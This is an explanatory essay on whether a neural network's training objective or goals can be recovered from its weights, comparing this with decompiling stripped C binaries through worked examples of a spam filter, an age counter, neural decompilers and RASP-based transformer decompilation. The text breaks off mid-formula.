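# Reading what a trained network was optimised for from its weights, compared with decompiling software

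## What compiling and training each throw away

Decompilation is the recovery of readable source code from a compiled program. Programmers write software in a language such as C, and a compiler translates it into machine code, which is often all that anyone outside the company can see. An analyst studying malware, or an engineer who has inherited a program without its source, runs a decompiler to turn the machine code into higher-level source code that behaves the same way. Mechanistic interpretability is a younger field with a similar aim for neural networks, the systems behind chatbots, image recognisers and game-playing agents. A trained network consists of weights, a few dozen to hundreds of billions of numbers that determine what it computes, and researchers try to work out from those numbers how the network works.

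People who draw the comparison sometimes hope that, just as an analyst can recover source code from a binary, somebody might recover a network's purpose from its weights: the data the developers trained it on, the measure they scored it by, or the outcome its behaviour is now directed toward. Whether that hope is reasonable depends on what compiling and training each destroy. A spam filter is small enough to follow through both processes.

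### A filter that somebody wrote

Suppose a programmer writes the filter below in C. Its two inputs are the percentages of an email's words that are "free" and "george".

```c
/* Bin junk mail, but never lose a letter from a friend. */
int is_spam(double pct_free, double pct_george) {
    double score = 2.0 * pct_free - 3.0 * pct_george;
    return score > 1.0;
}
```

*Options Controlling the Kind of Output*, a page in the manual of the widely used C compiler GCC, lists four stages the text can pass through to become an executable file: preprocessing, compilation proper, assembly and linking. The preprocessor replaces every comment with a single space, according to GCC's preprocessor manual, so the one line that records what the programmer wanted is lost before translation begins. Compilation proper turns the C into assembly language, a written form of the processor's own instructions, and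 replaces the name `pct_free` with a slot in the processor. The assembler turns those instructions into bytes, and the linker joins them to whatever other code the program needs. The name `is_spam` usually survives these stages in a table of symbols inside the file. Running the tool strip removes it, because strip "discards all symbols", according to Debian's manual page. The result is a stripped binary, which is a compiled program without function names, variable names or debugging information.

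Larger programs lose more. *A Systematic Survey of Decompilation* (Shimane, Yoda and colleagues, 2026), a review of 405 studies, describes how most information about types disappears, loops and if-statements become jumps between instructions, and a data structure may show up only as a pattern of memory offsets. Optimisation obscures the source further, because the compiler may copy a short function into every place that calls it, or write out the body of a loop several times. *SoK* (Kohli, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a review of source-code recovery with language models, calls compilation "inherently destructive". But the spam filter's binary, though it has lost the names and the comment, still holds all the instructions for sorting mail. It doubles one number, triples another, subtracts, and compares the result with 1.

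### A filter that training produced

For a trained filter there is real data. UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Spambase* (1999) is a collection of 4,601 emails with a label on each, spam or not spam. Fifty-seven numbers describe every email: the frequencies of 48 words and six punctuation marks or other characters, plus three measures of how long its runs of capital letters are. The legitimate mail came from the collectors' own work and personal correspondence, so the word "george" and the area code 650 are good signs that an email is not spam. (One of the four creators is George Forman, which presumably explains it.)

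The developer first picks an architecture, the fixed arithmetic into which the weights will go. The simplest choice is a single artificial neuron, with one weight $w_i$ for each input $x_i$ and one spare number $b$:

$$z = b + w_1x_1 + \dots + w_{57}x_{57}, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The second formula converts the score $z$ into a number $p$ between 0 and 1, which the developer treats as the probability of spam. The weights start at zero or at small random values, so at first the filter is useless. To improve it, the developer needs a loss, a number that measures how bad an answer was. The usual loss is $-\ln p$ for an email that is spam and $-\ln(1-p)$ for one that is not. For an email that is not spam, the loss is about 1.6 if $p = 0.8$ and about 0.1 if $p = 0.1$.

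Training then repeats one small step many times. With $y = 1$ for spam and $y = 0$ for real mail, and a small step size $\eta$, calculus gives the change in each weight that lowers the loss on an email:

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i - \eta\,(p - y)\,x_i$$

If the filter gives a real email a 0.8 probability of being spam, and 2% of the email's words are "george", the step lowers the weight on "george" by $1.6\eta$. After enough emails, that weight is strongly negative. The developer then stops training and saves 58 numbers, but not the emails, their labels, the loss or the step size.

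Game-playing agents and robots usually learn from a reward instead, a number that the developer's code assigns as the agent acts, with higher numbers being better. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) uses the standard definitions. A reward function $R(s, a, s')$ assigns a number to every move from a state $s$, by an action $a$, to a next state $s'$. A policy maps each state to probabilities over actions. The spam filter can be described in the same way. The state is the incoming email, the actions are "bin" and "deliver", and the developer might give 1 point for a right answer and subtract 20 for binning a real email. The trained network is the policy, and it contains neither the reward function nor the loss.

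### Olah's comparison, and what reverse engineers add

Chris Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022) draws an analogy between the two kinds of program in a five-row table. The last column below applies each row to the trained filter.

| Ordinary program | Neural network | In the spam filter |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | Mechanistic interpretability | Working out how it sorts mail |
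| Program binary | Network parameters | The 58 saved numbers |
| Virtual machine, processor or interpreter | Network architecture | "Multiply, add up, squash" |
| Program state, memory | Layer representation, activations | The values it computes for one email |
| Variable, memory location | Neuron, feature direction | The score $z$ |

The argument depends mostly on comparing parameters to a binary. Parameters do nothing without an architecture, just as a binary does nothing without a processor that can run it. The comparison also gives a reason to read weights. Even if each of the filter's 57 inputs could take only two values, there would be about 144 quadrillion possible emails, too many for anyone to understand the filter by listing its answers. Its 58 parameters describe its behaviour on every one of them. Reverse engineers avoid the same problem by reading code, and Olah is betting that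 researchers can avoid it by reading weights.

Olah expects the trouble to be in the last row. A line like `y = x + 5` means nothing to someone who doesn't know what `x` and `y` are, and reverse engineers rarely have the names. They must first decide which stretches of memory form one variable, then work out what it stands for. A network's activations, the values it computes on the way to an answer, pose the same problem. The spam filter has one obvious internal quantity, but in a large network a neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and the meaningful unit may be a direction across many neurons. Olah says finding these units is "arguably" the central task of the field.

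*Analogies between Software Reverse Engineering and Mechanistic Interpretability* describes a call between Neel Nanda and Itay Yona, an expert in reverse engineering software and hardware. Nanda was surprised to hear that full decompilation is rarely the goal. According to Yona, experts start with strong expectations, run the program on many inputs, make educated guesses, and then look for the few bits of evidence that would narrow those guesses down. For example, to find the code in Photoshop that checks a serial number, an analyst can set a breakpoint on every piece of code that opens a pop-up window, enter a wrong number, and see which breakpoint triggers. Yona also relies on motifs, such as a big block of floating-point multiplication near image-handling code. That block is very likely decompressing images, because little else in such a program multiplies that way.

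Much of this carries over to networks, including the split between static analysis (reading the code or weights) and dynamic analysis (watching them run), but some of it doesn't. Nanda notes that software represents its inputs in standard, easily recognised ways, whereas finding a network's representations takes a lot of work. Yona's advice to think as the programmer would have thought doesn't apply either, because no programmer designed the network's mechanisms. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers design only the training process and almost never understand the mechanisms it produces. For example, one small network learned to do modular addition (adding as on a clock face) using a Fourier transform, a method built on waves, where a person would have carried digits. Researchers worked out its method only afterwards.

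### Keeping a meaning versus searching for a score

Olah's table has no row for the compiler or the source code. Andrej Karpathy's essay *Software 2.0* (2017) supplies both. It treats the dataset and the architecture as the source code, and training as the step that "compiles the dataset into the binary". But it also describes training as a search through possible programs for one "that works". Compiling and searching are very different processes, and that difference is the main weakness of the comparison.

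A compiler must preserve the behaviour that the source program specifies. If the source avoids operations that the language leaves undefined, everything the compiled program observably does must be something the source allows. Compilers have bugs, but these count as bugs because they violate that standard, and at least one realistic C compiler has a machine-checked proof that it meets the standard. An analyst who recovers everything the binary does has therefore recovered the behaviour the source specified, though not necessarily how the source was written.

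No such requirement applies to an optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights. It moves the weights wherever the loss falls until the developer stops it, and the resulting network need not contain the objective or carry it out. The spam filter computes $p$ but never $-\ln p$. It couldn't compute its own loss on incoming mail, because the loss depends on the label and incoming mail has no label. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, make the general point that once training is over, a network's output "no longer depends on the base objective", their term for the training objective.

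Training is more like compiling if the dataset is treated as the source, as Karpathy does, but the two still differ. Filters trained on Spambase typically misclassify about 7% of emails, which is normal for a filter, but a compiler that mistranslated 7% of its statements would be unusable. The filter also learns rules that nobody meant as instructions, such as "mail that mentions George is fine", because they lower the loss as surely as general truths about spam do. According to the dataset's notes, anyone who wants a general-purpose filter must hide such clues or collect legitimate mail far more widely. Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, similarly argues that training that selects for reward selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies it.

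The objective can still be guessed from a filter's results. The Spambase notes report that a filter which must never reject a legitimate email lets 20 to 25% of the spam through. Someone who saw a filter with those error rates could reasonably guess that its developer had penalised false alarms heavily. But they would be inferring the scoring rule from the results, because the 58 numbers don't contain it.

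### Four things that "what is it for?" can ask

A reader can learn what the C program is for from its comment, or get a usable substitute for that answer from its code. Asking what a trained network is for raises four questions, and a good answer to one may leave the others unanswered.

1. The computation, meaning what the weights do to an input. The filter takes a weighted sum of 57 numbers and squashes it, with "george" pushing hard towards "deliver".
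2. The training task, meaning the data or environment. Here it was 4,601 emails, the legitimate ones from a small circle of correspondents.
3. The training objective, meaning the loss or reward that scored the network. Here it was $-\ln p$ or $-\ln(1-p)$, added up over the emails.
4. A learned goal, meaning an outcome that the trained network itself represents and steers towards. The filter hasn't got one.

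The last answer depends on a distinction Hubinger and colleagues draw between what a system is optimised to do and what it optimises for. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle because a designer searched for a shape that would, but the cap itself doesn't search for anything. They call a system an "optimiser" only if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. The spam filter keeps spam out without doing this, so it isn't an optimiser in their sense. A more elaborate filter might predict how the user would react to each email and pick the action with the best predicted result. That filter would contain a ranking of outcomes, which could differ from the training objective, as the goals of some game-playing agents do.

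Behaviour alone won't show which kind of filter one has. Hubinger and colleagues treat being an optimiser as a fact about internal structure, and TurnTrout observes in a later essay that different motivations can produce identical behaviour. This is a reason to look at weights, and also to be strict about what a successful reading has shown, so each of the following cases is scored against all four.

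The developer intended the spam filter never to lose a letter from a friend. In the C file, this intention was a comment, which the preprocessor removed. In training, it may never have reached the loss, which penalises a lost letter exactly as much as a piece of spam let through with equal confidence. If the intention had no effect on the weights, reading them cannot recover it.

### Why going backwards needs a prior

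A map is many-to-one when different inputs give the same output. Squaring is many-to-one because 3 and −3 both give 9, so someone who has only the 9 cannot tell which number was squared. Compilation is also many-to-one. The compiler produces the same instructions if `pct_george` is renamed to `x` and the comment is deleted. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) write in *Superset Decompilation* that "a single binary may admit many source programs".

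Bayes' rule shows what is left for the reader to supply:

$$P(\text{source} \mid \text{binary}) \propto P(\text{binary} \mid \text{source}) \times P(\text{source})$$

With the compiler and its settings fixed, the middle term is 1 for every source that compiles to this binary and 0 for every other. The binary therefore rules out some sources but gives no reason to prefer one of the rest over another. That choice depends entirely on the last term, the prior, which is what the reader expected before looking. For example, a person who sees a variable counting up from zero calls it `i` because programmers do. *Decaf* (2026), a paper on decompiling with neural models, describes such models as learning a distribution over possible source programs, which lets them suggest names that are no longer in the file. The suggestions are often good, but Kohli and colleagues warn that the same models can produce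 flawless-looking code that behaves slightly differently from the original.

Training discards distinctions that are harder to recover than names. Suppose one developer multiplies the loss on every real letter by ten, and another keeps the plain loss but puts ten copies of every real letter into the dataset. Summed over all the emails, the two losses are the same function of the weights. If both developers start from the same weights and use the whole dataset at each step, they end with the same 58 numbers, apart from rounding. The first developer changed the training objective and the second changed the training task, but nobody can tell from the weights alone which of them made the filter.

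Rewards have the same problem, and Skalse and colleagues work out its extent. Doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged. So does assigning any number $\Phi(s)$ to each state $s$ and adding $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for each move from $s$ to $s'$, where $\gamma$ is the factor, a little below 1, by which each further step discounts a reward. Over a long run, the added terms cancel in pairs until only $-\Phi(s_0)$ is left, which depends on the starting state and not on what the agent does. If two reward functions produce exactly the same expert behaviour, no number of demonstrations can distinguish them. Skalse and colleagues add that this often doesn't matter, because any of the remaining candidates will do if they all give the same result in the intended use.

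Their setting idealises the agent by assuming a known link between its reward and its behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop the assumption that the agent is rational. A chess player who wants to win and chooses well makes the same moves as one who wants to lose and gets every choice backwards. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that nobody can split a policy uniquely into a goal and a way of pursuing it. They also prove that preferring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem, because it fails to separate the true split from others that would lead to very bad decisions. Some assumption about what the agent values has to come from outside the observations. Someone reading the weights has more evidence than someone watching the moves, since the weights fix the steps between position and move, but still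 needs some view of what trying to win would look like in those steps.

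## A stripped C program

Rebuilding loops is a large part of a decompiler's work, but the spam filter had no loop. The function below loops through a list of ages and counts how many are at least 18.

```c
/* Only adults can vote. */
int count_adults(const int *ages, int n) {
    int adults = 0;
    for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) {
        if (ages[i] >= 18)
            adults++;
    }
    return adults;
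}
```

A compiler could turn this into the 21 bytes below. Real compilers often produce more tangled code, but these bytes would work on an ordinary Linux PC. Addresses and bytes are in hexadecimal, where 11 means seventeen. The names `eax`, `edx`, `esi` and `rdi` refer to registers, which are storage slots in the processor, and `edx` is the lower half of `rdx`.

```
00  31 C0        xor eax, eax              set eax to 0
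02  31 D2        xor edx, edx              set edx to 0
04  39 F2        cmp edx, esi              compare edx with esi
06  7D 0C        jge 14                    if edx is at least esi, go to 14
08  83 3C 97 11  cmp dword [rdi+rdx*4], 17 compare a number in memory with 17
0C  7E 02        jle 10                    if it is at most 17, go to 10
0E  FF C0        inc eax                   add 1 to eax
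10  FF C2        inc edx                   add 1 to edx
12  EB F0        jmp 04                    go back to 04
14  C3           ret                       return
```

The compiled code no longer contains the 18. For whole numbers, "at least 18" and "greater than 17" pick out the same ages, so a compiler may use either, and a programmer who wrote `ages[i] > 17` could get the same 21 bytes. Compilers often make this kind of swap. *DIRE* (Lacomis, Yin and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a `for` loop and a `while` loop that compile to identical assembly, in which the test "less than 10" has become a comparison with 9. LLVM, a widely used compiler toolkit, has a routine that treats "less than 1" as "at most 0". If the ages were stored as decimals, the compiler would have to keep the 18, because 17.5 is greater than 17 but less than 18.

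### From bytes back to a loop

The free Ghidra and the commercial Hex-Rays are two of the most widely used decompilers. *The Evolution of Binary Decompilation in the Modern Era* (Abusabha and Hwang, 2026) describes both as working in stages. This design goes back to a 1994 thesis by Cristina Cifuentes, who argued that a decompiler should be built like a compiler, with the roles of source and machine code reversed.

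Disassembly, the first step, turns bytes into instructions. This takes more than a lookup table because instructions on this processor vary in length and nothing marks where one begins. A disassembler that started at address 09 instead of 08 would decode `3C 97` as a comparison between a different register and a different number, and `11 7E 02` as an addition to some place in memory. It would miss the test for 17 and the jump after it, and would decode correctly again only from 0E. The decompiler then translates the instructions into an intermediate language that doesn't depend on the processor. Ghidra's is called P-code, and Hex-Rays's is called microcode.

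The next stage builds a control-flow graph, a map of which instructions can follow which. The decompiler splits the code wherever a jump starts or lands, which gives six blocks here. From the block at 04, the program goes either to 14, where it returns, or on to 08. From 08 it goes to 0E or skips ahead to 10. The block at 10 always leads back to 04, so the function contains a loop. Tracing these paths is easy because each jump instruction includes its destination. Some programs calculate a destination while they run, and Abusabha and Hwang describe systems that execute the binary to find where such jumps go.

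Data-flow analysis then tracks the values in the registers. The function reads `rdi` and `esi` before writing to them, so their values must come from outside. On Linux, callers put a function's first two arguments in those registers, so these are the two parameters. `eax` holds the function's return value. It starts at 0 and increases by 1 only in the block at 0E, so the function returns a count. `edx` also starts at 0, but it increases on every iteration, and the loop ends when it reaches the second parameter. This stage also merges each comparison with the jump that depends on it, so `cmp` and `jle` become one condition.

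The decompiler has to infer types from how the code uses each value. The instruction at 08 reads four bytes from memory, at a distance from `rdi` that grows by four on each round, so `rdi` points to an array of four-byte items. The processor has separate jumps for numbers that can be negative and numbers that can't, and `jle` is for those that can, so the items are probably of type `int`. The evidence is often weaker. *Augmenting Decompiler Output with Learned Variable Names and Types* (Chen, Lacomis and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an array of three characters, after which the compiler inserts one unused byte so that the next variable starts at a convenient address. In the binary, this looks the same as an array of four characters of which the program uses only the first three.

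What remains is to turn the jumps into loops and conditions. A circle of blocks with its exit test at the top becomes a `for` or a `while`, and a jump that skips one block becomes an `if` with the condition reversed. Where jumps fit neither pattern, the decompiler falls back on `goto`, the C statement that simply jumps elsewhere, and this is one reason decompiled code can be so unpleasant to read. The age counter needs none. In Ghidra's style, slightly tidied, the result looks like this:

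```c
int FUN_00101140(int *param_1, int param_2) {
    int iVar1 = 0;
    for (int iVar2 = 0; iVar2 < param_2; iVar2++) {
        if (17 < param_1[iVar2])
            iVar1++;
    }
    return iVar1;
}
```

As an account of the computation, nothing is missing. Anyone who recompiles this code gets a function that returns the right number for every list. But the word "adult" has gone, and so has any sign that the numbers are ages. The same function could count days warmer than 17 degrees or parcels heavier than 17 kilograms. The compiler has even made the surviving number less helpful, since 18 is a familiar legal threshold and 17 usually isn't. A sharp analyst might notice that "more than 17" means "at least 18" and think of adulthood, but that idea would come from knowing about the law. Even then the analyst wouldn't know whether the program was checking for voters or for people who may buy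 beer. (Of the four questions about purpose, only the one about the computation really applies here. Nobody trained this function, and it has no goal.)

### Guessing what the binary doesn't contain

Researchers have mostly used ordinary program analysis for the stages described so far. Shimane and colleagues counted 90 studies of lifting (the translation into an intermediate language) and of rebuilding loops and conditions, and 86 of them do not use machine learning as their main method. Researchers use learned models mainly to predict names, polish the decompiler's output, and translate whole functions in one go. The choice of method roughly follows whether the binary determines the answer or somebody has to guess it.

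Lacomis and colleagues built DIRE to guess the variable names missing from a stripped C program. To make the dataset, they compiled C projects from GitHub with debugging information, so the decompiled code kept the programmers' names. Then they stripped the same binaries and decompiled them again, which gave code with placeholders such as `v1`. They matched each placeholder to its original name by comparing the addresses of the instructions that use each variable, which stripping doesn't change. Finally, they trained a neural network to predict the names from the surrounding code. The dataset had about 1.26 million functions, a tenth of them set aside for testing, and a guess counted as right only if it matched the programmer's name exactly.

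DIRE got up to 74.3% of the names right, a striking result in 2019, but many of the test functions were also in its training data. Lacomis and colleagues made sure that no binary was in both the training set and the test set, but different programs often include the same library. DIRE scored 85.5% on functions whose body appeared in the training data and 35.3% on the rest, which implies that almost four-fifths of the test was familiar material. Lacomis and colleagues reply that real binaries are also full of well-known library code, which is fair. But analysts usually have the most trouble with code that nobody has seen before, and 35.3% is the more relevant figure for that code.

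Two years later, Chen and colleagues built DIRTY, which predicts types as well as names. It was trained on almost a million functions and could choose among 48,888 types that programmers had used in open-source code. It recovered 66.4% of names and 75.8% of types. DIRE had scored higher on names with an easier dataset, but recovered only 57.5% of them on DIRTY's. On functions absent from the training data, DIRTY's scores fell to 36.9% for names and 56.4% for types.

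Types probably held up better than names because the binary contains evidence about them. A variable that takes up four bytes can't have a type that needs eight, but it can have any name. Chen and colleagues tested how much this evidence matters by training a version of DIRTY without information about memory layout. Accuracy on types fell only from 89.9% to 88.4% for functions that were in the training data, but from 56.4% to 49.9% for new functions.

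The machine code contains far less evidence about names. Guessing them still works because software is "natural", as Lacomis and colleagues put it, meaning that programmers tend to write similar code and use similar names in similar places. A model trained on a million functions has a good prior over names. When it restores the name `size`, it is predicting what programmers usually call such a variable, since the machine code contains no trace of the word.

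This also explains a typical mistake. *Unleashing the Power of Generative Model in Recovering Variable Names* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a function that prepares a network packet by first filling a block of memory with zeros. The programmer called the block `packet`, but an earlier model predicted `buffer`. In the training data, programmers had called a block in that position `buffer` more than 500 times and `packet` only 25 times. The same model could choose only names from its training data, so it named the length of the packet's header `duk_len`, after an unrelated program it had trained on. The paper's own system, GenNM, builds names out of smaller pieces and uses information from the functions that call this one or that it calls. It correctly named the header length `ip_hdrlen`, which was not in its training data. It got 22.8% of such names right, compared with 17.3%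 and 8.5% for two earlier systems.

Asjad (2026), in *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code*, tried to measure directly how much of a model's good guess comes from the code in front of it. Asjad wrote 20 new functions that no model could have memorised, compiled and decompiled them, and asked Claude Sonnet 5 to supply better names. Asjad then replaced each occurrence of the decompiler's placeholders with a random one from the same function and asked again. After this scrambling, a loop's counter, the test on it and the step that increases it might carry three different names. Asjad scored the model's names by how similar in meaning they were to the real ones; chance gave about 0.24 and a good synonym about 0.43. The model scored 0.31 with the code intact, and scrambling changed that by about 0.001. Gemini 3.6 Flash, from a different company, showed no detectable change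 either.

The models may still have used the program. The experiment would have missed any effect smaller than 0.056, which is large compared with Claude's margin over chance of 0.072. The scrambling also left every operation and constant in place. A variable that goes up by 1 inside an `if` inside a loop looks like a count whatever its placeholder is, and Asjad accepts that the models may have named variables from such operations alone. If so, they inferred a variable's role from the operations and relied on their prior to choose a word for it. For the age counter, a model would very likely rename `iVar1` to `count`, but would arrive at `adults` only by luck. Asjad also found that the new code was about equally readable whether or not the input had been scrambled, so an analyst can't tell from its readability that the names are guesses.

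Some constants are much better cues than 17. *Idioms* (Dramko, Le Goues and Schwartz, 2025) shows a function that copies six numbers into a structure after subtracting 1900 from one of them. Stripping removed the function's original name, `real_time_2_tm`, and the names of the structure's fields, but it couldn't remove the 1900 without breaking the program. C's standard library counts years from 1900, so a lot of code about dates contains that subtraction. The paper's model named the function `set_date` and the fields `year`, `month`, `day`, `hour`, `min` and `sec`. None of those words was in the binary, but they tell the reader what the function is about, because 1900 is a number that programmers associate with dates.

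### Checking the guesses

Neural decompilers produce wrong instructions as well as wrong names, and wrong instructions are worse. To deal with this, the 2026 system *Decaf* has a language model with 22 billion parameters rewrite Ghidra's output 32 times, with some randomness. It then compiles all 32 versions and discards any that fail. If one of the rest compiles to exactly the same bytes as the target, the system picks it. Otherwise a second model compares each version's assembly with the target's and picks the one most likely to behave identically.

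The tests used functions from open-source projects, compiled with optimisation and stripped, and counted an answer as correct if the recompiled function passed all of its test cases. A single guess was correct 59.1% of the time. Choosing among 32 guesses raised this to 83.9%, and a perfect chooser would have reached 88.3%. Idioms scored 26.0% on the same test. The method works best if the analyst knows which compiler produced the binary. When *Decaf* recompiled the guesses with Clang, although GCC had compiled the target, the score dropped to about 70%.

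After *Decaf* fixed the way Ghidra exports code so that the pieces would compile, Ghidra alone was correct 80.3% of the time. The two language models and the 32 attempts therefore added less than four percentage points of correct behaviour over a traditional decompiler. They mainly made the code look more like something a person wrote. Turning Ghidra's text into the original source would mean changing about 71% of it, compared with about 56% for *Decaf*.

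The check can't verify the names, because changing a name doesn't change the bytes. In an example from the *Decaf* paper, the original function, `createDimensions`, takes a whole number and finds two numbers that multiply to it. *Decaf*'s first choice does the same thing correctly, but the function is named `get_shape`, the number is an `area`, and the two factors are the `cols` and `rows` of an `image_t`. Nothing in the original mentions images. The model added a plausible purpose for the factors, and nothing in the code marks that purpose as less certain than the arithmetic. An analyst who trusted the names would misunderstand what the function was for, despite understanding what it computes.

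### Intent in malware

Security analysts still regularly infer the purposes of stripped binaries, and they are often right. One case Lacomis and colleagues mention is Torpig, a network of hijacked computers that infected about 180,000 machines and collected 70 gigabytes of bank and credit card details. Defenders reverse engineered the program to work out which internet domains the infected machines would contact in future, so they could redirect the machines to their own servers.

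They didn't need the programmers' comments to do this. Whoever wrote Torpig wanted stolen data to arrive somewhere, so the program had to include instructions for sending it and a rule for finding the destination. A program written to carry out an intention has to contain the means of doing so, and an analyst can infer the intention from those means by assuming that the author was reasonably competent and wrote the code deliberately. That assumption is another prior, of the sort Armstrong and Mindermann say nobody can do without, but it's a very safe one for handwritten software, because people don't write code that collects credit card numbers for no reason.

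Analysts rarely see a function in isolation, and the rest of the program can also help explain it. A program that uses the operating system's libraries usually has to keep the names of the functions it borrows, and any text it shows on the screen has to be in the file. The age counter's purpose is hard to tell from its own code, but if the function that calls it prints "Eligible voters: %d", an analyst can tell that it counts people old enough to vote.

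Reverse engineering can't recover an intention that made no difference to the code. The packet function in Xu and colleagues' example comes from a program that exploits a known security flaw by sending a packet that overflows a block of memory. A researcher demonstrating the flaw and a criminal using it could compile the same file. Reverse engineering would show in detail what the packet does to the target, but not which of the two had sent it. There is also less reason to trust learned models on malware than on ordinary software. *Decaf* does not claim that its system works on malware, because the public code from which such models get their prior contains so little of it.

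### When the program is a neural network

Some compiled programs exist only to run a neural network. A phone or a camera may have to recognise images without an internet connection, so companies use special compilers, such as TVM and Glow, to turn a trained network into an ordinary executable file. *Decompiling x86 Deep Neural Network Executables* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) presents BTD, a decompiler for such files.

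An ordinary decompiler would return pages of C full of nested multiplications, correct but almost useless. BTD tries to recover the network itself. A network consists of standard operations, such as convolution (sliding a small grid of weights over an image), and the compiler usually turns each one into its own function. A trained classifier first identifies the operation each function performs. BTD then runs the program and records which function passes its results to which, which gives the order of the layers. Finally, it analyses the arithmetic symbolically, as formulas, to find the size of each layer and where each weight is stored in memory. One run on a meaningless image is enough, because these networks carry out the same operations whatever the image shows, whereas a single run of an ordinary C program may never enter half of its branches.

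Liu and colleagues processed 65 executables in 60 hours. For VGG, an image-recognition network with more than 100 million weights, the error rate was below 0.1% for the executable compiled by TVM and zero for the one compiled by Glow. Almost all of the recovered networks could be recompiled into programs that behaved identically to the originals. DnD, which another group developed at the same time, works across several kinds of processor, but Liu and colleagues say it examines the effects of compiler optimisation in less depth.

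BTD's classifier had a weakness much like DIRE's. Li, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *NeuroDeX*, found that about 58% of its training data for TVM was also in its test data, and that after they removed the overlap it often failed on files from other versions of the compiler. Their own decompiler uses a language model to recognise the operations instead. It rebuilt 88 executables almost exactly. On eight more, whose compilers had rounded the weights to save space, it recovered only similar networks, whose top prediction was right 72% of the time on average. Rounding loses information, as stripping does, and nobody can undo it from the file alone.

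None of these tools returns the loss that the developers trained the network with, and better tools wouldn't change that. The spam filter sorts mail without ever computing its loss, so a program built only to run it has no need of one. Developers therefore give the compiler a description of the layers and the finished weights, and the training code stays behind. The comment in the age counter at least reached the compiler before the preprocessor deleted it. The loss was never in the file that the compiler received. (An app that went on training its network on the user's phone would be different. It would have to contain a loss, or at least the formula for the updates, and a decompiler could find it.)

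The training data is missing for the same reason, although the layers can contain clues to it. A network with 1,000 outputs may well have been trained on ImageNet, a collection of pictures whose best-known version has 1,000 categories. Like the inference from 1900 to dates, this one depends on the reader already knowing what the number might refer to.

The analyst gets a list of layers and a very long list of numbers. For the spam filter, BTD's output would be a single layer with 57 weights and a bias. Olah compares a network's weights to a compiled binary, so decompiling the executable only brings the analyst to the point where interpretability research begins. Somebody still has to work out what the weights compute, and so far researchers have written the answer as a program only for some small transformers.

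## Small transformers turned back into programs

Transformers are the kind of network behind chatbots. A transformer reads a sequence of tokens, which may be letters, numbers or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each position. Parts called attention heads bring in information from earlier positions, and then a small network called an MLP transforms each position's list separately. The last step turns the list into a score for every possible next token. RASP, a programming language for describing transformers that Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav published in 2021, has operations that correspond to these parts. Kwon and Rager (2024), in *RASP*, describe it as a language built to mimic transformers. Its `select` operation chooses which positions to draw on, `aggregate` averages what is stored there, and other operations work on one position at a time.

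In 2023, Lindner and colleagues released Tracr, which compiles a RASP program into the weights of a transformer that does the same thing. Tracr made it possible to test a decompiler for networks the way Lacomis and colleagues tested DIRE, by compiling known programs and trying to recover them.

### Networks that had source code

Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, trained a neural network to turn transformers compiled by Tracr back into RASP programs. They generated about 533,000 random RASP programs of 5 to 12 lines and compiled them, discarding any that Tracr couldn't handle properly. Their decompiler, whose design they adapted from OpenAI's speech-to-text model Whisper, takes in the compiled transformer's weight matrices one by one and writes out a program piece by piece. They tested it on 1,000 new programs in two ways. In the first test, the decompiler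 predicted each piece of the program given all the earlier pieces of the true source. In the second, it was given its own earlier output instead.

| Result | Shown the true source so far | Working alone |
|---|---|---|
| Identical to the source | 30% | 26% |
| Runs without errors | 60% | 91% |
| Does the same thing as the source | 41% | 73% |

The paper's headline figures, over 30% identical and over 70% equivalent, come from different columns. The right-hand column matches the situation of someone who has only the weights, so its figures of 26% identical and 73% equivalent are a fairer summary. The decompiler probably produced more working programs alone because it could stay consistent with its own earlier choices.

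Many of the programs that differed from the source were still correct. In one example, the source took the absolute value of a variable, while the decompiler's version kept the variable if it was above zero and otherwise returned zero. The variable was a count, which can't be negative, so the two versions always give the same result. Thurnherr and Riesen add that two different RASP programs may compile to the same weights, just as two C programs may compile to the same binary.

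Thurnherr and Riesen acknowledge that this is far from reading a real network. Tracr's weights are mostly zeros with a few regular patterns, whereas training produces dense, untidy weights. The decompiler was also about a thousand times larger than the networks it could decompile. Even a much better decompiler would not remove a more basic difference, which is that a trained network has no source program. Thurnherr and Riesen could report "26% identical" only because they had the original programs to compare against, whereas a program extracted from a trained network can be checked only against the network itself.

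The experiment also shows that a program can have source code without having a purpose. An algorithm assembled the programs at random, so nobody could learn what one was for, even from a perfect copy.

### Rewriting a trained transformer

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, work with networks that came from ordinary training. These were small transformers in the style of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, with one to four layers. Huang and colleagues trained each of them on a single task, such as sorting a list or finding the most frequent letter in a string. (*Weights to Code*, another 2026 paper, extracts programs from a special "Discrete Transformer" instead, which makes the job easier but leaves open what ordinary transformers do.)

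Their method writes the network as a program in D-RASP, a dialect of RASP that they designed for the purpose. A D-RASP program starts with two variables, `token` and `pos`, which record the token at each position and the position's number. Both are tables of zeros and ones. If the third letter of a string is "b", the third column of `token` has a 1 in the row for "b" and a 0 in every other row.

These tables help because every row has a known meaning, which isn't true of the numbers inside a transformer. The network begins by turning each letter into a list of, say, 256 numbers, and no single one of them need stand for anything. This is the problem of missing variables that Olah expected to be the hard part. D-RASP gets around it by multiplying matrices together. Let $t_i$ and $t_s$ be the columns of `token` for positions $i$ and $s$, let $E$ be the matrix that turns a letter into 256 numbers,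 and let $Q$ and $K$ be the two matrices with which an attention head compares positions. Leaving aside the position numbers, the score that decides how much position $i$ draws on position $s$ is

$$(E t_i)^\top Q^\top K\,(E t_s) = t_i^\top \left(E^\top Q^\top K E\right) t_s$$

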